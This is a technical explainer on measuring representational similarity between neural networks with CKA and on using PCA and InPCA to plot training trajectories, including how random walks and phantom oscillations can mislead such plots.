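Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, and minimizing that sum makes the RSM unique in linear networks and in many ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues suggest that shared representations may come from this kind of pressure or from another pressure toward robustness to weight noise. This would explain why the representations of trained networks vary so much less than the function they compute allows.

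However, weight decay is probably too slow to explain the similarity that Kapoor and colleagues found after one epoch of ImageNet. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, both common choices, weight decay alone takes 100,000 steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their original size. At 256 images per step, that is about 20 epochs.

Small starting weights could have an effect earlier in training. Small training steps do not unbalance a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so a network that starts near zero stays almost balanced during training. Braun and colleagues trained an MNIST network from small weights, and it developed a geometry that reflected the digit classes. But standard starting weights are larger, and in networks that use them, the shared inputs and architecture are a more plausible cause of the early similarity.

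The evidence from recurrent networks is mixed, since the weight penalties that Huang and colleagues tested affected dynamics and geometry differently. The explanations are also compatible, because the task can determine which features a network needs while a preference for small weights determines how strongly it represents each one.

### A few directions can dominate CKA

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), the effect of changing one principal component grows with the square of its variance. Suppose each of two networks has one direction with a variance of 100 and 99 directions with a variance of 1. If they share the first direction and have nothing in common in the other 99, CKA is

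$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+99}\approx0.99.$$

The shared direction accounts for only half of each network's total variance, but almost all of the CKA score. CKA can therefore be high despite large differences in the remaining directions, which the next layer may amplify and use. One check is to remove the largest components and compute CKA again. Another is to also compute a measure such as the normalized Bures similarity, which depends on a component's variance linearly instead of quadratically.

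CKA can also be misleadingly low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong, task-irrelevant noise. If the original representation has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ probe inputs, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes work by Davari and colleagues, who could change CKA at will by moving a subset of the inputs in representation space, without changing the network's behavior.

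### Chance levels and other controls

Two unrelated representations can have a high CKA if it is computed on too few probe inputs. For two independent random representations with $d$ equally varying units each and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 768 units, it is 0.43 for 1,000 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. CKA approaches 1 as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other network's, and computing the score again. They repeat this 200 times and take roughly the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$. A raw score $s$ above the threshold becomes

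$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

and a lower score becomes zero. If the threshold is 0.44, for example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.29. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. The maximum of many scores is high even by chance, so the shuffled comparisons have to include the same search.

To measure how much similarity comes from the inputs alone, a study needs untrained networks with the same architecture, tested on the same inputs. Shuffling does not measure this, because it destroys the correspondence between the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a representation depends on the probe data as well as the model, so models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree. Repeating the comparison on several kinds of input can show how much a result depends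 on the choice of input.

A debiased version of CKA also reduces the effect of having few inputs, though unlike the ordinary score, it can be negative. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular correction can give values arbitrarily close to zero for perfectly matching representations if researchers record only a few neurons. This mostly affects studies of brains, since researchers can record every unit of an artificial network. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) adds that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased.

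None of these corrections removes the freedom that comes from parameter symmetries. The third unit in A+ responds consistently to the inputs, so it would still affect the score after any correction for chance. For ReLU networks, we can merge duplicate units, delete units with no effect on the output, and balance the weights of the rest before comparing the networks.

Sun and Toneva deal with this freedom by comparing sets of networks. They create variants of a model by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task, then check whether the model's representation is closer to those of its own variants than to that of another model. The score is 0 if it is always closer to its own variants, and near 1 if it is closer only about half the time, in which case this test cannot distinguish the two models.

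Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each procedure. Networks that used the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different procedures based on sorting, and only 0.01 between procedures based on sorting and those based on counting. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have separated them. The method requires knowing which parts of a model can change without affecting how it does the task. For trained language models, they took this information from earlier studies for one task and identified the parts with an existing method for another.

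## How can several training runs be drawn in the same coordinates?

Scores such as CKA compare networks two at a time. A plot of whole training runs can also show where their paths separate and whether they meet again. We can use PCA to make this plot from a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per measurement. Each column must mean the same thing in every row, and whether it does depends on what we measure.

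| Measurements in the columns | Same meaning within one run? | Same meaning across seeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on fixed inputs | yes | yes |
| Weights | yes | only after matching |
| Activations of a hidden layer | yes | only after matching or rotation |
| Inner products between inputs (the RSM) | yes | yes |

### One run in weight space

Within one run, each weight keeps its position from checkpoint to checkpoint, so PCA can be applied to the checkpoints directly. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) used PCA to draw the path of a nine-layer image classifier. The paper first showed that a randomly chosen axis captures almost none of the movement, because two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.0008 for a million weights.

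Li and colleagues subtracted the final weights from the weights at each epoch and applied PCA to the differences. The first two components accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation. In some plots, the training path circled the solution while the learning rate was high, then turned sharply toward a minimum when the learning rate dropped.

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) applied PCA to the attention matrices of small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 97. Some of these networks grokked, meaning they fitted the training examples early but solved new ones only much later. In those runs, one component accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, well above the share for a random walk.

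Xu measured the weights relative to their values at the start of the run, while Li and colleagues measured them relative to their values at the end. For a single run, this choice makes no difference because PCA subtracts the average.

### Two runs with the same function

Take the network $f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$. In run A, the first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 10, and its output weight $s$ rises steadily from −1.5 to 1.5. The second unit's weights are zero. Run B is the same with the two units swapped. Written as vectors $(w_1,w_2,v_1,v_2)$, the runs are

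$$A:\ (10,\,0,\,s,\,0),\qquad B:\ (0,\,10,\,0,\,s),\qquad -1.5\le s\le1.5.$$

Both networks compute $s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$ at every step. Each moves 3 units in a straight line, but the centers of the two lines are 14.1 apart.

If we stack the checkpoints of both runs and apply PCA, the gap between the runs contributes a variance of $(14.1/2)^2\approx50$, while movement within the runs contributes only $3^2/12=0.75$. The first component points from one center to the other and explains 98.5% of the total variance. Each run is a single dot on this axis, so it shows only which run a checkpoint belongs to. The movement is spread equally over two further axes, because A changes $v_1$ and B changes $v_2$.

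Subtracting each run's starting weights would make both paths start at the origin. But the paths would then leave it at right angles to each other, as if the networks were learning different things.

### More runs need more axes

The centers of ten equally distant runs need nine axes of equal variance. Any two of these hold 2/9, or 22%, of the variance between the runs. Tahir and Katz (2020), in *Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks*, found almost exactly this share. They trained small networks from random starts to predict the fuel consumption of cars. They then moved each network through weight space so that its weights shrank while its training loss stayed constant and close to zero. PCA on these paths gave the following shares:

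| Runs in the PCA | Variance explained by two components |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 79.9% |
| 10 | 21.0% |

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trend in image classifiers, where the share explained by the top few components fell in proportion to the number of different starting weights.

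In one of Tahir and Katz's plots, ten runs appear to move toward the same region. But when they averaged the runs' final weights, the resulting network had a higher loss than the individual networks. Shrinking weights could explain at least part of the apparent convergence. If two weight vectors at a right angle both shrink from length 10 to length 5, the distance between them falls from 14.1 to 7.1, although the angle stays the same.

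### Matching the weights before PCA

In the two-unit example, swapping B's units makes the two runs identical. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) applied this idea to classifiers with one hidden layer. Guan divided two collections of online posts and reviews into consecutive time windows and trained ten networks with different random seeds on each window, which gave 350 networks for one collection and 560 for the other. Guan then used weight matching to align the ten networks in each window with a common average.

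PCA on all the matched weight vectors in a collection gave each network a position in shared coordinates. Guan averaged the positions of the ten seeds in each window and used these averages to divide each timeline into phases. Classifiers did better on other windows from their own phase than on windows across a phase boundary, even after a correction for the time between windows. The matched coordinates therefore contain information about the data, not just about the seed.

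For larger networks, matching may leave most of the gap between runs. Suppose two runs have weight vectors of length 10, and matching raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.5. The variance between the runs falls from 50 to 25, which is still 33 times the variance within a run that moves 3 units, so the first axis would still mostly separate the runs. In a transformer, the residual stream also needs to be rotated before the weights are comparable.

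### Outputs as coordinates

A network's output on a fixed input means the same thing whatever the order of its hidden units. The two-unit runs A and B give the same outputs at every step, so they follow the same path in function space.

As a small example of PCA on outputs, suppose two runs each have three checkpoints, and at each checkpoint we record one number for each of two probe inputs. Both runs start with the outputs (0, 0) and end with (4, 4), but they differ at the middle checkpoint. The average of all six output pairs is (2, 2). After we subtract this average, the first component is the direction (1, 1) and the second is (1, −1).

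| Network | Outputs | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs, start | (0, 0) | −2.83 | 0 |
| Run A, middle | (3, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Run B, middle | (1, 3) | 0 | −1.41 |
| Both runs, end | (4, 4) | 2.83 | 0 |
| Reference solution | (4, 0) | 0 | 2.83 |

The first axis follows progress from start to end and explains 89% of the variance. The second shows how the runs differ along the way. We chose the axes without using the reference solution in the last row. To place it, we subtract the same average from its outputs and find its position on these axes. Run A passes much closer to it than run B does.

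### Joint trajectory PCA

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied this method, called joint trajectory PCA, to 24 small transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs $(x_k,y_k)$, where $y_k=t\cdot x_k$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.125$. The hidden vector $t$, called the task, stayed the same within a sequence. The transformer had to predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs. The runs differed in task diversity $M$, the number of different tasks in training, which ranged from 1 to 32,768. One further run had an unlimited supply of tasks.

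A transformer can solve this problem in two main ways. Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs alone and works for new tasks too. The other method, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), takes a weighted average of the $M$ training tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs better. If the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $y$ contains their labels and $E_m$ is the sum of squared errors of task $t_m$ on these pairs, the two estimates are

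$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,\qquad \hat t_{\text{dMMSE}}=\frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/(2\sigma^2)}\,t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

For example, suppose inputs have one dimension, the training tasks are $t=1$ and $t=-1$, and the only earlier pair is $x=1$, $y=0.8$. Ridge regression estimates $0.8/1.125\approx0.71$. The dMMSE estimate is almost exactly 1, because the pair makes $t=-1$ very unlikely.

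The steps of joint trajectory PCA are:

1. Fix a set of inputs. Carroll and colleagues used 512 sequences from one task that belonged to the training set of every run.
2. Compute a checkpoint's predictions on all of them and write these in one row. With 16 predictions per sequence, the row has 8,192 numbers.
3. Do this for every checkpoint of every run and stack the rows. With 24 runs and 2,203 checkpoints each, the matrix $F$ has 52,872 rows.
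4. Subtract from each column its mean over all runs and checkpoints. Call the row of means $\bar f$.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition $F=U\Lambda V^{\top}$ of the centered matrix. The first two columns of $V$, written $V_2$, are the shared axes.
6. Plot each checkpoint $f$ at $(f-\bar f)V_2$ and join the points of each run in order.

### Runs that bend toward ridge regression

The resulting plane explained 27.5% of the variance. The first axis roughly tracked the loss on the fixed sequences, and the second tracked the difference between ridge regression and dMMSE. Three patterns appeared as task diversity increased:

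- With few tasks, runs went straight to dMMSE.
- With an intermediate number, they first bent toward ridge regression and then turned toward dMMSE. The bend grew stronger as the number of tasks increased toward the threshold.
- With 362 tasks or more, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

Runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended somewhere in between.

PCA can produce bends in a path even when nothing meaningful happens, so Carroll and colleagues also measured the loss on sequences from new tasks. For runs with 16 to 128 tasks, this loss first fell toward that of ridge regression and later rose toward that of dMMSE. With 128 tasks, it began to rise after about 14,700 of 150,000 steps. The loss and the plot both support the view that these transformers learned a general method and later specialized in their training tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ridge regression is the simpler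 solution, while dMMSE is more complex but eventually gives a lower loss.

The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence had the most influence on the second axis. Few pairs come before these predictions, so the two methods still give clearly different answers. Recording only the last prediction in each sequence could have made the difference hard to see.

The plot made with 16 sequences resembled the one made with 512. The choice of checkpoints mattered more, because PCA weights every row equally. Carroll and colleagues combined checkpoints at every 100 steps with extra ones concentrated early in training. The concentrated set alone gave a plot similar to the combined one, but the evenly spaced set gave a noticeably different one.

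All 24 transformers started from the same weights, so the experiment compares training data rather than seeds. Carroll and colleagues note that the method also works for different seeds, and none of its six steps requires the same starting weights.

### Adding reference solutions and new runs

Ridge regression and dMMSE have no weights, but they make predictions. Carroll and colleagues computed each method's predictions on the same 512 sequences, wrote them as a row $g$, and placed the method at $(g-\bar f)V_2$. They left these rows out of the PCA, so the axes came from the transformers alone. Including the rows could have shifted the second axis toward them. Because they were left out, the match between that axis and the difference between the two methods is a result of the experiment.

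A new run can join the plot in the same way, as long as it uses the same inputs in the same order. Its position in the plane may hide a large difference, however. The squared distance from the plane is

$$\lVert g-\bar f\rVert^2-\lVert(g-\bar f)V_2\rVert^2,$$

and two networks can share a position in the plane while lying far apart in the remaining directions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also computed distances between the transformers and the two methods from the full set of predictions.

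If a new run differs from the old ones mainly in directions outside the plane, its curve won't show the difference. We can recompute the axes using all the runs, but this also changes the positions of the old runs.

### Comparing predicted probabilities

Networks with different architectures can also be compared by their outputs, although their weights could not fit in one table. Mao and colleagues analyzed 2,296 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with six architectures ranging from 0.3 million to 43.9 million weights. The training runs also varied in optimizer, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and starting weights. About 70 checkpoints per run gave a total of 151,407 models.

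Mao and colleagues compared the probabilities that these models assigned to the ten classes. Probabilities are more suitable than a classifier's raw scores, because adding the same number to every class's score changes the scores but not the prediction. Their measure was the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over $N$ images:

$$d_B(u,v)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}.$$

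The Bhattacharyya distance between the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.067. The distance from a model to the correct labels is half its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.

PCA can start from the squared distances between points instead of their coordinates. Put the squared distances between $m$ models in a matrix $D$ and compute

$$W=-\tfrac12LDL,\qquad L=I-\tfrac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

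Each eigenvector of $W$, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the models' positions on one axis. Mao and colleagues used Bhattacharyya distances in place of the squared distances, a method called intensive PCA (InPCA). Some eigenvalues can then be negative. For these, InPCA uses the square root of the absolute value and subtracts the squared difference along that axis instead of adding it:

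$$d_B(u,v)=\sum_k\operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)\,(x_{u,k}-x_{v,k})^2.$$

Three predictions for one image show why a negative contribution can be necessary. The predictions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have a distance of 1.614, and (0.5, 0.5) has a distance of 0.256 from each. If we treat these numbers as squared lengths and put the three predictions on a line, the middle one is at a squared distance of $1.614/4=0.404$ from each end. This is more than 0.256, and an ordinary second axis could only increase it. A second axis that contributes −0.148 brings it down to 0.256.

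Three InPCA axes captured 76% of the structure of the distances on the training images and 63% on the test images. In a smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, they captured 84%. These percentages use squared eigenvalues, so they can't be compared directly with Carroll and colleagues' 27.5%. They still show that very different networks pass through a small part of the space of possible predictions. Mao and colleagues suggest this happens because typical data vary mainly in a few directions and because networks usually start near the same point, where every class has the same probability.

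### Comparing runs at equal progress

Two runs can follow the same path at different speeds, so they would seem to differ if we compared them at the same training step. Mao and colleagues instead compared runs at the same progress from ignorance, where all classes are equally likely, to the truth, where the correct class has probability 1.

For each image, the square roots of the class probabilities form a vector of length 1, so every prediction is a point on a sphere. The shortest path on the sphere from ignorance (equal probability for every class) to truth (probability 1 for the correct class) is an arc. The point on this path closest to a model is the one with the smallest angle to the model's predictions, averaged over all images. The model's progress is that point's position on the path, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth.

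With two classes and one image, ignorance (a probability of 0.5 for each class) is 45 degrees from the truth. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 is $\arccos\sqrt{0.9}=18.4$ degrees from the truth, so its progress is $1-18.4/45=0.59$.

Mao and colleagues interpolated between checkpoints and averaged the Bhattacharyya distance between two runs over all levels of progress $s$:

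$$d(u,v)=\int_0^1 d_B\big(u(s),v(s)\big)\,ds.$$

Architecture affected a run's path the most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one but made more progress in the same number of steps. Networks that differed only in their starting weights stayed close together. On the training images, their median distance from their group's average prediction was about 0.05 throughout training. Almost all pairs of groups with different training settings were farther apart than that. Networks with distant weights can therefore make nearly the same sequence of predictions, at least on images they were trained to fit.

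### Adding models to an InPCA plot

InPCA has no matrix $V$ that turns a new row of predictions into a position. A new model $w$ needs its distances to the $m$ models already in the plot. Center these distances with the original averages:

$$W_{wu}=-\tfrac12\Big(d_B(w,u)-\overline{d_B(w,\cdot)}-\overline{d_B(u,\cdot)}+\overline{d_B}\Big),$$

where the bars are averages over the original models. The position of $w$ on axis $k$ is then

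$$x_{w,k}=\frac1{\lambda_k}\sum_{u=1}^{m}W_{wu}\,x_{u,k}.$$

Mao and colleagues used this kind of projection to test whether a few points are enough to define the axes. They built axes from only four points: ignorance, truth, and two averages of models at early and late stages of progress. They then projected the trained models onto these axes. For ten seeds of one architecture under three optimizers, the axes preserved the distances about as well as axes fitted to all the models. Most of the plot's structure therefore comes from the common start and end and how the paths curve between them.

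Ordinary PCA on the same probabilities explained even more, 91% with three components on the training images. Despite this higher percentage, it misrepresented some distances. Paths of different architectures that were close in Bhattacharyya distance looked clearly separate. The direct path from ignorance to truth looked close to some training runs, although it was far from every run.

### Hidden activations within one run

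Hidden units keep their numbering during a run, so all of the run's checkpoints can be drawn on the same axes. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (2026), Chen and Bonner trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet and applied PCA to a table of the finished network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Each component is therefore a pattern of activity across units. They then projected the activations from every earlier epoch onto these components.

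The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance took longer, and some kept changing until the last epochs. Individual units did not divide into early and late groups in this way. Chen and Bonner conclude that components are a better basis than units for studying how features develop.

Projecting earlier activations onto axes from the finished network shows how closely they resemble the final ones. A feature that appeared and vanished during training might hardly show up on those axes. A rotation of the layer's activity could also move it away from them without changing the geometry, as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model of drift. Comparing the checkpoints' RSMs would distinguish a rotation from a change in geometry.

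### Hidden activations across seeds

Activations from networks trained with different seeds first need a common orientation. One way is to choose a reference network and use the Procrustes method to find, for every other network, the rotation that brings its final activations closest to the reference network's. We then apply each network's rotation to all of its checkpoints, write each checkpoint's activations on the fixed inputs as one row, and stack the rows for PCA.

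Fitting a new rotation at every checkpoint would bring the runs closer together, but it would also erase any rotation that happened during training. Using one rotation per run keeps this movement in the plot, but a rotation that fits at the end may fit badly earlier on.

The RSM avoids the choice of rotation. If we center the activations and divide each RSM $K$ by its length $\lVert K\rVert_F$, the squared distance between two networks is

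$$\left\lVert\frac{K_1}{\lVert K_1\rVert_F}-\frac{K_2}{\lVert K_2\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2=2\,(1-\mathrm{CKA}).$$

PCA on these matrices therefore produces a map in which networks with higher CKA are closer together. Two networks with a CKA of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, those with 0.88 are 0.49 apart, and those with 0 are 1.41 apart. The two networks whose activations differed by a 90-degree rotation would lie at the same point. The map also has CKA's weaknesses, such as its emphasis on a few directions of large variance.

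An RSM for 1,000 inputs has 500,500 different entries, but a much shorter description can also provide shared coordinates. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) describes one layer's weights at each checkpoint with six numbers from persistent homology, a method that tracks connected clusters and loops in a set of points. Before PCA, it puts the six numbers on a common scale using the mean and standard deviation over all seeds, training conditions and checkpoints together. Scaling each run separately would give the same position to different values in different runs.

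## What can a PCA picture of training get wrong?

PCA can show a smooth, orderly path for a process that has no direction. The standard example is a random walk, which takes every step in a new random direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that if the walk is long and the space has many dimensions, a few components hold most of the variance. Plotted on those components, the walk looks like a training run making steady progress.

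### Why a random walk looks smooth

Take a walk of $n$ steps, each of length 1, in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions. Random directions in such a space are almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is therefore

$$\lVert x_s-x_t\rVert^2\approx|s-t|.$$

Almost every such walk has these distances. PCA can work from distances alone, so it produces almost the same picture each time, whatever directions the walk took.

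Let $u(t)$ be the walk's position on one component after $t$ steps. Then $u$ is an eigenvector of the centered distance matrix, with eigenvalue $\lambda$. As a function of $s$, the distance $|s-t|$ is V-shaped, with its only kink at $s=t$. Taking second differences removes everything except the kinks, and the eigenvector equation becomes

$$u(t+1)-2u(t)+u(t-1)=-\frac{u(t)}{\lambda}.$$

The left side measures how sharply the curve bends. The curve bends back toward zero in proportion to its height, so it is a wave. The same calculation at the first and last steps shows that the wave is flat at both ends, which leaves only cosines:

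$$u_k(t)\propto\cos\frac{\pi kt}{n},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The variance falls with the square of $k$. Because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$.

| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Movement along this axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | From one side to the other |
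| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | Across and back |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | Across, back and across again |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% | Across and back twice |

The first twelve components hold 95% of the walk's variance. On the first two axes, the walk's coordinates are proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\tfrac12\cos2\theta$. Since $\tfrac12\cos2\theta=\cos^2\theta-\tfrac12$, the walk traces a parabola, and its second coordinate reverses direction exactly halfway through. The first and third axes give an S-shape. Both are Lissajous curves, which appear whenever two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies.

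Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the formulas. The steps can follow any distribution with a mean of zero, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps. The curves are noisier in fewer dimensions. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* plots walks in 5, 25, 100 and 500 dimensions. The walk in 5 dimensions looks random, the one in 25 shows some order, and the one in 500 is a smooth curve.

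### Trained networks compared with random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then looked at real training runs of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 (10,000 steps) and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (150,000 steps). They saved the weights at every step for short stretches at the beginning, middle and end of each run. The ResNet has about 25 million weights, so they projected its weights onto 30,000 random directions.

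At the start of training, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk does. By the middle, its variance was spread more evenly over the components after the first, as in a random walk inside a bowl. Each step of such a walk includes a pull toward the minimum, proportional to the distance from it. In many dimensions, this pull does not bring the walk back to the minimum. If it removes 1% of the distance at each step, the walk ends up wandering about seven step lengths from the minimum.

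The variances of the ResNet's principal components matched those of a random walk, except that the first was much larger, especially near the end of training. A random walk with a constant drift has this pattern, because the first component picks up the drift. In a walk of 1,500 steps, a drift of only 5% of the random step length raises the first component's share of the variance from 61% to about 86%.

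A network can be learning even when a PCA picture of its training looks like a random walk. The ResNet reached 71.5% accuracy on new images, although most of its components looked like those of a random walk. *The purposeful drunkard* therefore goes too far when it argues that such a picture means the updates are random and the network is not learning. The ResNet's learning could lie in the drift or in movements too small to stand out, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

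A PCA picture also can't show that the loss landscape is simple. Li and colleagues found that two components held 40% to 90% of the variation in their training paths, and suggested that large, nearly convex regions of the landscape could explain this. But two components would hold 76% of the variation in a random walk on a completely flat landscape.

### A baseline for one run and for many

We can check how much of a plot a random walk would reproduce by simulating one with the same number of checkpoints and the same distances between consecutive checkpoints. For a plot of outputs, the simulated steps should also have the same covariance as the real ones, because a network's outputs on similar inputs tend to change together.

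Standard tests for the number of components can fail on data that drift randomly. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) studies economic data in which many series wander over time without any common cause. A few components explained nearly all the variation, and the usual criteria wrongly indicated a few common factors. Shuffling the data, as a commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests, doesn't give a reliable test either. PCA ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling whole checkpoints changes nothing. Shuffling each column separately removes the dependence between successive checkpoints, so even a random walk would look highly structured by comparison.

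The baseline is much lower when several runs share the axes. If $m$ independent random walks of equal length start from the same point, each of the first $m-1$ components explains a share of about

$$\frac{8/\pi^2}{m-\tfrac23}.$$

Two principal components explain only 7% of the variance in 24 random walks. Carroll and colleagues found 27.5% for 24 transformers, which is about four times this baseline but far below the 76% for a single walk. The comparison is rough because it assumes evenly spaced checkpoints and steps in many independent directions. Movement in fewer directions would raise the baseline.

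The plot also changes shape. On the leading axes, each walk follows a straight ray from the common start, with a position proportional to $\sin(\pi t/2n)$. It slows toward the end, so it looks like a run converging on its own solution. Rays that spread apart and slow to a stop are therefore weak evidence that different runs have found different solutions.

### Phantom oscillations

PCA can produce wave-shaped components that don't correspond to any oscillation in the data. Random walks are one case of this problem, which Shinn described in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that any signals that vary smoothly in time or space produce such components, as do signals that are shifted copies of one another. Very different datasets can therefore have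 similar components.

Konstantin (2012) gives an example of the second cause in a blog post. He repeats each of 50 random values five times, then makes 1,000 copies of the resulting list, each shifted by a random amount. The original list has no periodic pattern, but the principal components of the copies are sines and cosines because the covariance between two positions depends only on how far apart they are.

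PCA on a table of loss curves, with one row per run, could also give leading components that look like waves, even though no run's loss oscillates. This could happen if the loss drops in the same way in every run but at different steps. Lining up the runs by progress instead of training step removes most of this effect.

In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this pattern to argue that the structure in its plots is real. Its networks learned properties of atomic nuclei, and the first two components of their embeddings for the number of protons showed a split between even and odd numbers. This alternation has the highest possible frequency, so if it came only from smoothness, it would appear among the last components. The argument is weaker for the slower periodic structure in the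 same plots.

### When does a turning point mean something?

A random walk plotted with PCA reverses direction on the second axis halfway through, so a single training run that bends toward some solution and then away from it may show only this effect. Carroll and colleagues guarded against this possibility by checking the bend toward ridge regression against the loss on new tasks.

That loss reached its minimum much earlier in the run with 16 training tasks (at about step 2,570) than in the run with 128, and the turning points on the second axis coincided with these minima. The runs had the same length and checkpoints, so smoothness alone would not explain why the turn came later in the run with 128 tasks.

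A Lissajous-like curve can still contain real information. Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* argues that if training goes through stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed, and the turn on the second component tends to fall near the middle. The commenter had proved only part of this and advised caution. A turning point is most convincing when a measurement not used in the PCA changes at the same time.

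### Paths that meet only in the plane

Two checkpoints can overlap in a PCA plot and still be far apart in the full space. Checkpoints that are far apart in an ordinary PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full space, because projection never lengthens distances. *Validation in Principal Components Analysis Applied to EEG Data* warns that distances between points on the components can be biased estimates of the true distances, especially in small samples.

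The share of variance that the plane explains indicates how much the plot leaves out. If the plane explains 27.5% of the variance, a typical checkpoint is 1.6 times as far from the plane as its projection is from the plot's center. When two paths cross in the plot, we should therefore compute the distance between the two checkpoints from the full set of weights or outputs. If that distance is about the same as elsewhere along the paths, the crossing is an artifact of the projection.

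Some InPCA axes subtract from the squared distance, so two points in an InPCA plot can look farther apart than they are, as well as closer together. The distance therefore needs checking whether the points look close or far apart.

### Large variance, little effect on the loss

PCA finds the directions in which the weights move most, and these can be directions that hardly affect the loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show this for a random walk in a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The walk soon stops spreading along the steep directions but keeps spreading for much longer along the shallow ones, which eventually dominate the components.

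Suppose the noise is equally strong in two directions, but the pull toward the minimum removes 10% of the remaining distance per step in the steep direction and 0.1% in the shallow one. In the long run, the weights' variance is about 95 times larger in the shallow direction. Yet the noise raises the loss by about the same amount in both, because the increase depends on the variance multiplied by the curvature. In the extreme case of a parameter symmetry, the weights can move any distance without changing the loss.

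We can test how much each component affects the loss by moving the finished network a fixed distance along it and measuring the change. Moving the network the same distance in random directions shows whether the component matters more than they do. A component with a small effect may still record how training proceeded, but the small effect rules out the claim that the network learned the task mainly by moving in that direction.

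### The choice of checkpoints and runs

A stage of training with more checkpoints has more influence on the PCA axes. Suppose a run moves 10 units along direction $a$ and then 10 units along a perpendicular direction $b$. The first axis lies 17 degrees from $b$ if 10% of the checkpoints come from the first stage, and 17 degrees from $a$ if 90% do, so changing only the share of checkpoints from each stage rotates the axis by 56 degrees.

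Carroll and colleagues tried spacing checkpoints evenly and concentrating them early in training. Neither is the correct choice, but drawing the plot both ways shows which features depend on the spacing. One can also choose checkpoints at equal distances along the path, so that a long stretch with little movement does not dominate the PCA.

The number of runs matters in a similar way. Suppose all runs behave alike except one, which stays 10 units away in a direction of its own. With $N$ runs, this direction has a variance of

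$$100\cdot\frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right),$$

which is 25 for two runs, 9 for ten and about 1 for a hundred. Adding ordinary runs can therefore push the unusual one off the leading axes. Its distance from the plane still reveals it, so a list of the runs with the largest distances is a useful companion to the plot.

### Axes that hold for new runs

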